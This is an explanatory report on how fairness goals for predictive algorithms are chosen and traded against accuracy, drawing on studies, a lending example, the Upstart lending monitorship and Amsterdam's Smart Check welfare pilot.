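Researchers mostly choose fairness measures that other researchers have used. Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, in *How is fairness measured in practice?*, reviewed 312 papers published between 2015 and March 2025 on the fairness of predictions from real data. The papers used 144 different measures. In 75.3% of them, researchers justified their choice by citing earlier use, and only 4.8% gave evidence that the measure suited the case at hand. The review doesn't cover companies' unpublished work, where developers don't have to justify their choice.

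Software developers often don't know which fairness measure to pick. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. The projects measured fairness between groups more than between individuals. The paper also analysed 4,212 posts about problems with the libraries, and found that users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation and often asked others which method to follow. Some of the projects were only learning exercises, so they are weak evidence about the systems organisations use on people.

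In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) came closer to observing how practitioners choose a fairness goal. They interviewed 30 practitioners in 2022 while each worked on a realistic task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty already knew one of two fairness toolkits, which are packages of ready-made code for measuring and reducing gaps. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task with it.

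The toolkits helped beginners notice fairness issues. Before the tutorial, beginners did not readily think about fairness, but afterwards they discussed unfair predictions and compared measures. However, 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically. They ran every available measure without considering what it meant, or accepted a model once it reached a certain value on measures they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the ten beginners did this, compared with two of the eleven most experienced participants. One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

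Talking to people may have shaped participants' views more than software did. All ten participants who had worked with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines judged fairness measures by how they would be used. The study is too small to show that the conversations caused this, and people who care about fairness may seek such conversations out. Still, one beginner said the interviewer's questions had changed their view more than the toolkit had.

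### How large a gap to tolerate

The four-fifths rule is often the default, even outside the employment tests American regulators wrote it for. It is a ratio, whereas the retailer's 3-point limit is a difference, so a tool can pass one and fail the other. If a tool sends 3% of men and 1% of women to interview, the 2-point gap is within the retailer's limit, but women have a third of men's chance, which fails the four-fifths rule. If it sends 60% of men and 50% of women, the 10-point gap exceeds the retailer's limit, but the ratio is 83%, which passes the four-fifths rule. A retailer that interviews few applicants can therefore make its policy look strict by stating it in percentage points.

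No calculation can determine the right tolerance. Narayanan gives the example of Amazon, which said it chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016 based on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. How close to equality Amazon should have come depends on how far a company must make up for segregation and income gaps that it didn't create. Narayanan thinks this is a question for democratic politics, because a scholar can find a fairness definition to support almost any answer. Lawmakers don't always address the question. For example, New York City's audit law requires employers to publish ratios of selection rates but sets no pass mark.

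### Who signs off

Technical staff may already have made the important decisions by the time a manager approves a system. Narayanan considers this especially troubling in government, where programmers have no authority to decide whose interests come first and may choose whatever is easiest to compute. Narayanan argues that the move to algorithms for allocating donated organs put maximising overall benefit ahead of other moral considerations, such as what particular patients deserve, with little public debate. Occasionally the target comes from outside the company, as with the target Meta agreed to in court for its advertising system.

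The people a system scores rarely have a say in its fairness goal. None of the 312 papers in Putman and colleagues' review reported consulting them about how to assess fairness, and only two consulted the people who would use the system.

It isn't obvious what affected people would choose. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked each of 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in one of four areas (medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages). One question in the hiring version offered a tool that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, a tool that had no favouritism but was highly incorrect, and two compromises.

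Preferences varied with the type of decision, so a regulator couldn't apply one answer from the survey to every case. Participants also had a broader idea of fairness than the formal definitions. They included privacy and the risk of manipulation, and saw unfair results as inaccurate. In three of the four settings they preferred a human decision-maker, which no toolkit offers as an option. Using hair colour kept the question simple, but people might accept less bias, or disagree more, if the favoured group were defined by race.

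Verheyden and colleagues tested whether lay people understand fairness measures well enough to help choose them. They gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing four measures for a job-recommendation system. The data was synthetic, with biases planted in it. Participants had to name the worst-off group for a trait of their choice. Of the 70, 42 answered correctly, 14 answered wrongly, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the trait ("gender") instead of the group ("female").

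Participants could find the worst-off group without much understanding of the measures. After using the dashboard, they had a median score of only 43% on a test of how the measures worked. Their self-rated understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). The HR employees did no better than the job seekers. An organisation that asks the most confident people to choose a measure could easily get poor advice.

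These participants spent only about 17 minutes on the tasks, and nothing depended on their answers. A standing group could learn more. In a 2020 article, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus proposed a rotating panel of stakeholders to investigate the effects of algorithms. Stoyanovich and Wood reprinted the article in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

### How law narrows the choice

American lenders are in a similar position to employers, who can be liable for a gap between groups and still be barred from closing it with separate cut-offs. Black and colleagues describe the case of Upstart, an online lender whose model used information about applicants' education. In 2020 Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax investigate the model for racial discrimination.

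The investigators found a legally relevant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then looked for a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. The law can require a company to adopt such a model. They rejected the standard fairness algorithms from the outset, apparently because many use race to adjust the model or its thresholds. Instead they built models with different combinations of inputs and measured the racial gap in each.

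The investigators found a less discriminatory model, but it predicted somewhat less well, and there is no settled rule for how much accuracy a lender can lose before two models stop being equivalent. The search also took so long that Upstart updated its model before the search ended. Legal considerations had shaped the measure (approval rates) and the permissible fixes, but had not settled how much loss of accuracy was acceptable. Black and colleagues think investigators would do better to search the whole design process for causes of disparities, including the choice of what to predict. That approach can use race to compare finished models without using it in any applicant's score.

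Federal pressure to carry out such searches has since weakened. In April 2025 an executive order directed US agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 went further for employment. State laws still apply but differ. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits AI systems built or used with intent to discriminate, and specifies that a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. The retailer would therefore need to monitor its interview gap in Illinois even if it didn't intend to discriminate, while the Texas law gives it much less reason to.

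The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. It doesn't specify which fairness measure to use or how much disparity is acceptable. It helps with missing data by letting providers process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring and credit, to December 2027 at the latest.

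### Can anyone choose a goal in advance?

All of this assumes that an organisation can decide what it values and then build a system to match. Narayanan doubts this, drawing on *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that how much an official prefers one value to another depends on how much of the other they would have to give up, which changes from one decision to the next. A general ranking of values leaves out this information. Officials therefore compare specific policies and choose one, and only then discover how they weigh the values. They can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about why it is good.

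A conventional algorithm doesn't allow for this, because someone has to specify its objective before training starts. The retailer's managers may want both equal treatment and good hires, but they probably couldn't say how many good hires they would give up to narrow the gap by one point. Narayanan warns that when nobody can answer such questions, the most persistent party may get its way, or the programmers may decide themselves.

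Managers may be able to set a fairness goal, such as a 3-point limit, without weighing every value against every other. But they won't know how many good hires the limit would lose them until someone has built the tool.

A stronger reply is that writing a goal down exposes it to challenge. Narayanan accepts this, and wants goals that the public can read so that nobody can add their own values unnoticed. In the health-care study, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity because they knew that the tool predicted cost. If a committee of doctors had favoured expensive patients out of habit, without stating a rule, outsiders would have had much more trouble identifying the cause.

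The two positions are compatible if the organisation writes its goal after comparing real candidate models but before using any of them on people. Narayanan similarly suggests that officials set goals while they build and evaluate models. A hospital director who can't say in the abstract how to weigh cost against illness could look at the three models in the table above and choose one. But a company could also look at its results first and then adopt whichever measure its favourite model passes. To guard against this, it would have to publish the options it rejected along with the goal it chose.

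## How much accuracy does a fairness goal cost?

Computer scientists usually treat a fairness goal as a limit in an optimisation problem. The designer looks for the system with the fewest errors among those that keep the gap between groups within a tolerance, ε. With statistical parity as the goal, the problem is:

minimise P(F ≠ Y)

subject to |P(F = 1 | G = a) − P(F = 1 | G = b)| ≤ ε

As before, F is the system's decision, Y is the true outcome and G is the group. The accuracy lost to a fairness goal is the lowest error possible with the limit minus the lowest error possible without it. This loss can't be negative, because a designer without the limit can still choose any system that meets it. The loss is zero if the most accurate system, or one of several tied for most accurate, already meets the limit.

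All this assumes that the designer can find the best system and measure its errors correctly. Designers often can't do either, which is partly why researchers disagree about how much a fairness goal reduces accuracy.

### A lending example

A lender has money for 900 loans and receives 2,000 applications, 1,000 each from Groups A and B. In Group A, 600 people would repay with probability 0.9 and 400 with probability 0.4. In Group B, 300 would repay with probability 0.9 and 700 with probability 0.4. The lender knows these probabilities.

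If the lender approves the 900 safest applicants, it can expect 810 of them to repay, but it approves 60% of Group A and only 30% of Group B. If it instead makes 450 loans to each group, it runs out of safe applicants in Group B after 300 and has to make the other 150 loans to riskier people. It can then expect 735 repaid loans, 405 from Group A and 330 from Group B.

| Lending rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Gap in approval rates | Repaid loans |
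|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 900 safest applicants | 600 | 300 | 30 points | 810 |
| Just within the four-fifths rule | 500 | 400 | 10 points | 760 |
| Equal lending | 450 | 450 | 0 | 735 |
| Equal lending with better data | 450 | 450 | 0 | 810 |

Equal lending therefore reduces the number of repaid loans by 75, or 9%. It also harms some applicants in both groups. In Group A, 150 safe applicants no longer get loans, and in Group B, about 90 of the 150 extra borrowers default. The size of the loss depends on the fairness goal. Calibration would cause no loss here, because the lender's probabilities are already right for both groups.

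Plotting repaid loans against the gap in approval rates shows the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of achievable systems in which neither fairness nor accuracy can improve without making the other worse. In this example the frontier is a straight line, and each point by which the gap narrows means 2.5 fewer repaid loans. With a fuller range of risks, it would usually be a curve, because the lender would start by swapping applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who hardly differ. Closing the first few points of the gap would therefore lose fewer repaid loans than closing the last few.

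No lender can get above the frontier, but a lender can easily fall below it. If the lender chose 900 applicants at random, it would have no gap on average but only about 563 repaid loans, far fewer than it could get without becoming any less fair.

Better data can improve the available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Suppose bank records show that 150 of Group B's 700 riskier applicants would repay with probability 0.9. The other 550 must then have an average repayment probability of about 0.26, lower than previously estimated. Group B now has 450 safe applicants, so equal lending gives 810 repaid loans and no longer reduces the total.

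### Three places to intervene

A designer can pursue a fairness goal by reweighting the training data, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model. In the lending example, 70% of Group A and 55% of Group B would repay. If the designer counts each repaid loan in Group B as 1.14 loans and each default as 0.83, and each repaid loan in Group A as 0.89 and each default as 1.25, both groups appear to repay at the overall rate of 62.5%. The designer then trains a model as usual. Reweighting works with many kinds of model, but it trains the model on data in which Group B repays more often than the records show. If the records are right, this makes the model less accurate.

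Adversarial debiasing changes the training objective. The designer trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's score, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. A larger penalty generally reduces both the gap between groups and the first model's accuracy.

With separate thresholds, the lender can equalise approval rates without changing the model, by lowering the cut-off for Group B and raising it for Group A until the rates match. If the scores are accurate, this method loses the least accuracy, because the lender still picks the safest people within each group. But the lender has to know each applicant's group and treat people with the same score differently, which American law generally forbids.

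American lenders tend to be even more cautious. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. Many lenders believe they can't use protected traits at any point in building a model, so they avoid most modern methods of reducing bias. Instead, most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining. In many firms, the people who build the model can't see the results of the bias tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Some of the accuracy that lenders seem to lose by pursuing fairness is probably lost because they search for fairer models this way.

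### Evidence from real data

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* that algorithms without fairness constraints do the most for public safety. The same logic applies to the lending example, because if the risk estimates are right, a decision-maker who doesn't follow the risk ranking gets a worse result. Other researchers have reported trade-offs in child welfare, hiring and advertising.

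Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani were more optimistic in 2021. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as evidence that a developer can sometimes reduce discrimination without giving up accuracy.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of American property tax, found that fairness and accuracy usually improved together. It used records of 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. Counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, an official estimate of their sale price. Assessors usually know less about a home than its buyers do, so their estimates tend towards the local average, overvaluing cheap homes and undervaluing expensive ones. As a result, owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in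 tax.

The fairness goal is that everyone pays the same share. Smith and colleagues checked it with three measures. One, the price-related differential, is the average ratio of assessment to price, divided by the ratio of the average assessment to the average price. Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $300,000 home at $270,000. The average ratio is 1.05 and the ratio of averages is 0.975, so the differential is 1.08. A differential above 1.03 counts as unfair to owners of cheap homes. Smith and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by the average percentage error.

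By another of the three measures, 98% of counties overtaxed cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones, but those counties may have differed from the rest in other ways. Smith and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they gave a model more information and tested it on the most recent year of sales.

In the first, they built two models for each county, one using three facts about each home, such as its size and age, and another adding up to 12 more. In the second, they started from each county's actual assessments and added census data about the neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race. They left out the 17 states that cap increases in assessments.

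| | More facts about each home | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant change in accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other got worse | 1 | 9 |

Census data made no significant difference in most counties, but where it did, fairness and accuracy almost always improved together. It also lowered the average assessment in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

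Such good results may not occur everywhere, partly because many counties were probably far below the frontier. In a 2019 survey of assessors' offices, only 16% used automated valuation models, although the respondents weren't a representative sample. The experiments added information and never imposed a fairness limit, so they show how little accuracy a county loses when it moves up towards the frontier, but not how much it would lose by moving along it. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs could be more common in offices that already have good models.

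The second reason is that the goal is about errors. If every assessment matched the sale price, the tax would be perfectly proportional. By contrast, a lender with perfect foresight and unlimited money would still violate statistical parity, because it would approve 70% of Group A and 55% of Group B.

In property tax, fixing errors can make the results less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the most expensive fifth appealed their assessments four times as often as owners in the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals therefore correct overvalued expensive homes more often than overvalued cheap ones, which makes assessments more accurate on average but the tax more regressive.

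### What limited data adds to the cost

A designer has to estimate the true frontier from a sample. A lender, for example, may have thousands of applications but repayment records for only a few hundred borrowers, and fewer for some groups than others.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, worked out what this adds to the cost. They considered a linear model that has to serve two groups, where the same characteristics predict the outcome differently in each. The designer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the model that minimises

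λ × (error for Group A) + (1 − λ) × (error for Group B)

Setting λ to 1 gives the best model for Group A, and setting it to 0 gives the best model for Group B. Under mild conditions, a value between 0 and 1 gives the model with equal errors for both groups, and varying λ traces out the whole frontier.

A designer with a limited sample gets a model with a higher weighted error than the one they were aiming for. One group's error may also rise while the other's falls, even if the weighted total hardly changes, so a lender that meant to give both groups equal weight could end up favouring one of them. With more data, the possible distance from the target shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as many records.

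If the lender knows the characteristics of all its applicants and lacks only repayment records, it should collect more of those records from groups that have a larger weight in its objective and whose characteristics vary more. If it doesn't know the characteristics, and what predicts repayment differs greatly between the groups, it should collect similar numbers of records from each, even if it cares more about one group than the other.

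### Accuracy against a biased record

The formula at the start of this section counts an error whenever the decision differs from Y, which in practice is the recorded outcome. If the records are biased, the measured loss of accuracy from a fairness goal will be wrong.

Suppose the retailer has employed 100 men and 100 women as store managers. Half of each group were good at the job, but supervisors gave good ratings to only 40 of the 50 good women. A tool that reproduced the ratings exactly would score 100% for accuracy, although it would be wrong about ten women. A tool that identified every good manager would differ from ten of the ratings and score 95%. The retailer would conclude that treating women fairly lowers accuracy by 5 points, even though the fair tool would be right about more managers.

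In the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues from problems like this that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, only a choice between measures of accuracy. The hospital tool fits this argument well because it predicted costs, while hospitals wanted to find sick people.

Cofone is right that the trade-off isn't universal, but it does exist in some cases. In the lending example, the probabilities are correct, and equal lending still results in 75 fewer repaid loans. Cofone also argues that some goals, such as equal error rates, can't conflict with accuracy because they are about accuracy. This seems mistaken, because a designer can equalise error rates by making more errors about the group that the system serves better. This is a form of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while nobody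 gains.

Anyone who blames biased records needs independent evidence of the bias, as the researchers had in patients' health data. Such evidence is hard to get in lending because, if an old model wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, the data used to judge a new model has no repayments from them.

### Searching among equally accurate models

A designer may also be able to reduce a gap without giving up accuracy. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the data, so two runs of the same procedure can produce models that are about equally accurate but have quite different gaps. A company could train many models, discard the inaccurate ones and use the one with the smallest gap. This is one way to look for the less discriminatory alternatives that American law can require.

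Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop such a search, which sceptics say could go on forever because the next model might always be better. The company decides what it costs to train another model and how much it values a smaller gap. After each model, it calculates an upper bound on how much the next one is likely to help, and it stops when the expected benefit is worth less than the cost. The calculation accounts for the possibility that the smallest measured gap may be partly due to chance in the test data.

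In searches on public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models. A basic search this short is hard to reject as too expensive. But the results also suggest that retraining the same kind of model soon stops helping, and that a company might do better to change the inputs or the quantity it predicts.

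The stopping rule also lets the company decide which models are accurate enough, and lenders differ widely on this. According to Black and colleagues, a few train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance, while others accept almost no loss. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders will let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

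### The Upstart dispute

The Upstart investigation shows how important this question can be. Earlier lenders had settled it in private, but Upstart's outside monitor published its reasoning and some of the numbers.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) counts a disparity when a group's approval rate is less than 90% of the comparison group's, which is a stricter test than the four-fifths rule. Only Black applicants fell below that line, so the monitor searched for an alternative model. It varied the training settings as well as the inputs, and ruled out any model that would create a significant new disparity for another group.

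The monitor decided how much accuracy Upstart could lose by looking at how uncertain the existing model's accuracy was. Upstart tested its model by splitting its loan records into parts, training on all but one and measuring the error on the part left out. The monitor used the variation in error between parts to calculate a margin of about 10 points either side of the average error, on a scale it kept confidential. It considered an alternative model accurate enough if its average error was within that margin. The margin was fairly narrow, since it covered only about 68% of the likely results.

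The monitor focused on two alternatives:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 90% |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not already replaced the model under investigation. Model 4 helped Black applicants more but was outside the margin.

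Upstart would have gained from either model, because it earns a fee on each loan. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have borne the direct cost, much as a fairness target for Meta's advertising system can raise costs for advertisers. But the profit figures are calculated as if the existing model's predictions were correct, so they are biased against any model whose predictions differ. They also omit the profit from people whom the existing model wrongly rejected, and there were probably some, since it overpredicted defaults.

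The monitor also tested whether a small loss of accuracy would last. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five parts of the data. The monitor had used later data to choose the alternative's inputs, so the test wasn't clean. Still, it suggests that an accuracy advantage in testing can mostly disappear within months.

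Upstart was not persuaded. It compared two models directly on each part of the data, and considered an alternative worse if the difference was statistically significant. An invented example shows why the two methods can disagree:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Alternative's error | 104 | 122 | 93 | 114 | 132 | 113 |

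The alternative is worse on every part, so Upstart's method would reject it. Under the monitor's method, the existing model's average has a margin of about 7 points, so an average of 113 is acceptable.

Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate than another, because comparing the models directly removes the variation caused by some parts of the data being harder for both to predict. But with enough data it can detect differences that are too small to matter. The monitor was trying to decide whether the difference mattered. The monitor's margin isn't a very good measure of that either, because a lender with a noisier test can be asked to give up more accuracy. If the data had been divided into the larger number of parts Upstart normally used, the margin would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just have met it.

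A more direct question is what loss the company accepts elsewhere. The evidence on this somewhat favours Upstart, which normally replaced a model only if the new one reduced the error by at least 1 point, so 4.8 points is a lot by that standard.

The two sides never agreed. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), explains that alternative models often score worse than a company's existing model because the company built the existing model to do well on the same measure. A company that insists on equal performance will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing".

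Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 90% test. It also began using adversarial debiasing in its searches, but mainly when a group's approval rate fell below 80% of the comparison group's, citing the operational cost. Upstart says its approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. The investigation therefore ended without independent evidence that the new searches had helped Black applicants get loans.

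American lenders now have less reason to give up accuracy for fairness. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees much of consumer lending, published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule's effective date is 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Lenders may still face lawsuits, because courts have consistently read the Act as allowing such liability, according to Black and colleagues. But one lawyer they interviewed said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review", and their interviewees worried more about regulators' examinations than about lawsuits.

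## Does a fairness goal met in testing hold in real use?

A test on past records shows only how a system would have treated people in the past. In 2022 Amsterdam found that its model for screening welfare applications was biased against people without Dutch citizenship. The city corrected the model until the bias had nearly disappeared, but when it used the model on live applications, it found bias against Dutch citizens. The city shared its code and results with journalists, so outsiders can see what went wrong in unusual detail.

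### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call applicants in or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them, without bias against vulnerable groups.

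The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score, and applications scoring above 0.56 went for investigation.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data-protection officer approved the project, but an advisory council that included welfare recipients did not. The city dropped some inputs in response to the council's comments. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

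### Which measure Amsterdam chose

The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", meaning that staff would judge it to need a closer look. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published by an investigative newsroom, gives the first version's results:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
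| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate, meaning that a larger share of their flags were wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated and that every group should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city only has to check the people it flags. For the false positive rate, it would also have to find out how many of the people it didn't flag had nothing wrong with their applications.

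The drawback is that the false positive share is calculated over everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. If the city had met its goal by lowering the non-Dutch false positive share to exactly 13.70%, a non-Dutch applicant whose application didn't need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an equivalent Dutch applicant.

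Lighthouse Reports sometimes calls the false positive share the "false positive rate", which makes the bias among blameless applicants look smaller than it was. It reports that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship, but that figure compares false positive shares. Among blameless applicants, the model was 70% more likely to flag those without Dutch citizenship than those with it.

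### Reweighting

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

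The city tried to fix the nationality gap by reweighting the training data. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe the standard method:

1. Count the training records in each combination of group and outcome.
2. Calculate how many there would be if group and outcome were unrelated.
3. Divide the second number by the first. The result is how much each record in that combination counts in training.

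Suppose the training data contain 800 people with a Western nationality, half of them investigation-worthy, and 200 with a non-Western nationality, three-quarters of them investigation-worthy. Overall, 55% of the records are investigation-worthy, so the weights are:

| | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 400 | 440 | 1.10 |
| Western, nothing wrong | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
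| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 150 | 110 | 0.73 |
| Non-Western, nothing wrong | 50 | 90 | 1.80 |

With these weights, 55% of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to associate signs of a non-Western nationality with risk. Amsterdam moved the weights in the same directions.

The method makes group and outcome unrelated in the training data, which pushes the model towards statistical parity. Any effect on the false positive share, which the city's goal concerns, is a by-product. Smart Check also had no nationality input, so the weights could work only through inputs that correlated with nationality. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that fairness corrections are less predictable in such cases.

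Their own simulations show how reweighting can shift errors between groups. In one set, the smaller group made up a fifth of the population and had the higher base rate, and the model missed a smaller share of its cases than of the larger group's. Reweighting narrowed this gap from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group, whose miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would not have noticed the rise in the smaller group's miss rate. In medicine, the extra missed cases are patients who go without care. In a welfare check, a missed case spares someone an investigation, and the people likely to be harmed are blameless members of the other group, whose scores go up.

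In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, states that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

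The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports overstates the impossibility theorem when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The theorem only rules out exact equality on every measure. In the first model, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants could have narrowed three of the four gaps. The fourth, in false discovery rates, would probably have widened, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often and the city would have dropped the most doubtful ones first.

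### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the register entry gives the pilot's dates as April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias had reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also failed at its main purpose, because it sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking the right ones.

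The project's staff wanted about another year to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

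The fairness goal was useful in one respect, because the city kept measuring after launch, found that it was missing its target, and stopped the pilot within months. If it had relied on the earlier tests, it would have kept believing that the model was fair. But stopping didn't make the screening fair, because the city went back to caseworkers, who were biased in the same directions as the pilot model, according to the city's own analysis. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

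### Why did the bias reverse?

One possible cause is that the people the model scored in the pilot differed from those in its training data. More than half of the training records were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This difference probably explains why the model flagged too many people. For example, a model might flag half of the people whose applications have problems and a quarter of everyone else. Among 1,000 people of whom half have problems, it would make 250 correct flags and 125 wrong ones. If only 7% have problems, it would make 35 correct flags and about 233 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would easily have solved the excess flagging.

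By itself, though, the lower base rate should have made the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants again, so it doesn't explain the reversal. The version of the model that meets the city's goal exactly flags 26% of blameless Dutch applicants and 34% of blameless non-Dutch ones. If only 7% of each group had problems, nearly everyone would be blameless, and the false positive shares would be about 24% for Dutch applicants and 32% for non-Dutch ones. The pilot's applicants may have differed from earlier ones in other ways, such as assets or housing, but we can't tell from the published totals.

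The reweighting may also have overcorrected. In one of Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, a decision tree model missed cases at nearly the same rate in both groups until reweighting created a 4.3-point gap. If Amsterdam's new applicants had a smaller nationality gap to begin with, the same weights could have pushed the model too far the other way. Running the unweighted model on the pilot's applications would help test this. But overcorrection for nationality is a poor explanation for the reversal between men and women. The city never adjusted the weights for sex, and in testing the reweighted model wrongly flagged men as often as before.

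Another possible cause is the labels. Whether an application deserves investigation is a judgement, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. In the pilot, a "false positive" was a case where the model flagged someone and a member of staff disagreed. If staff were quicker to clear women than men, the model would appear to flag women wrongly more often, even if it treated the sexes alike. The Amsterdam data don't show whether the labels were biased, or in which direction. To find out, the city could have had several people judge the same applications without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality.

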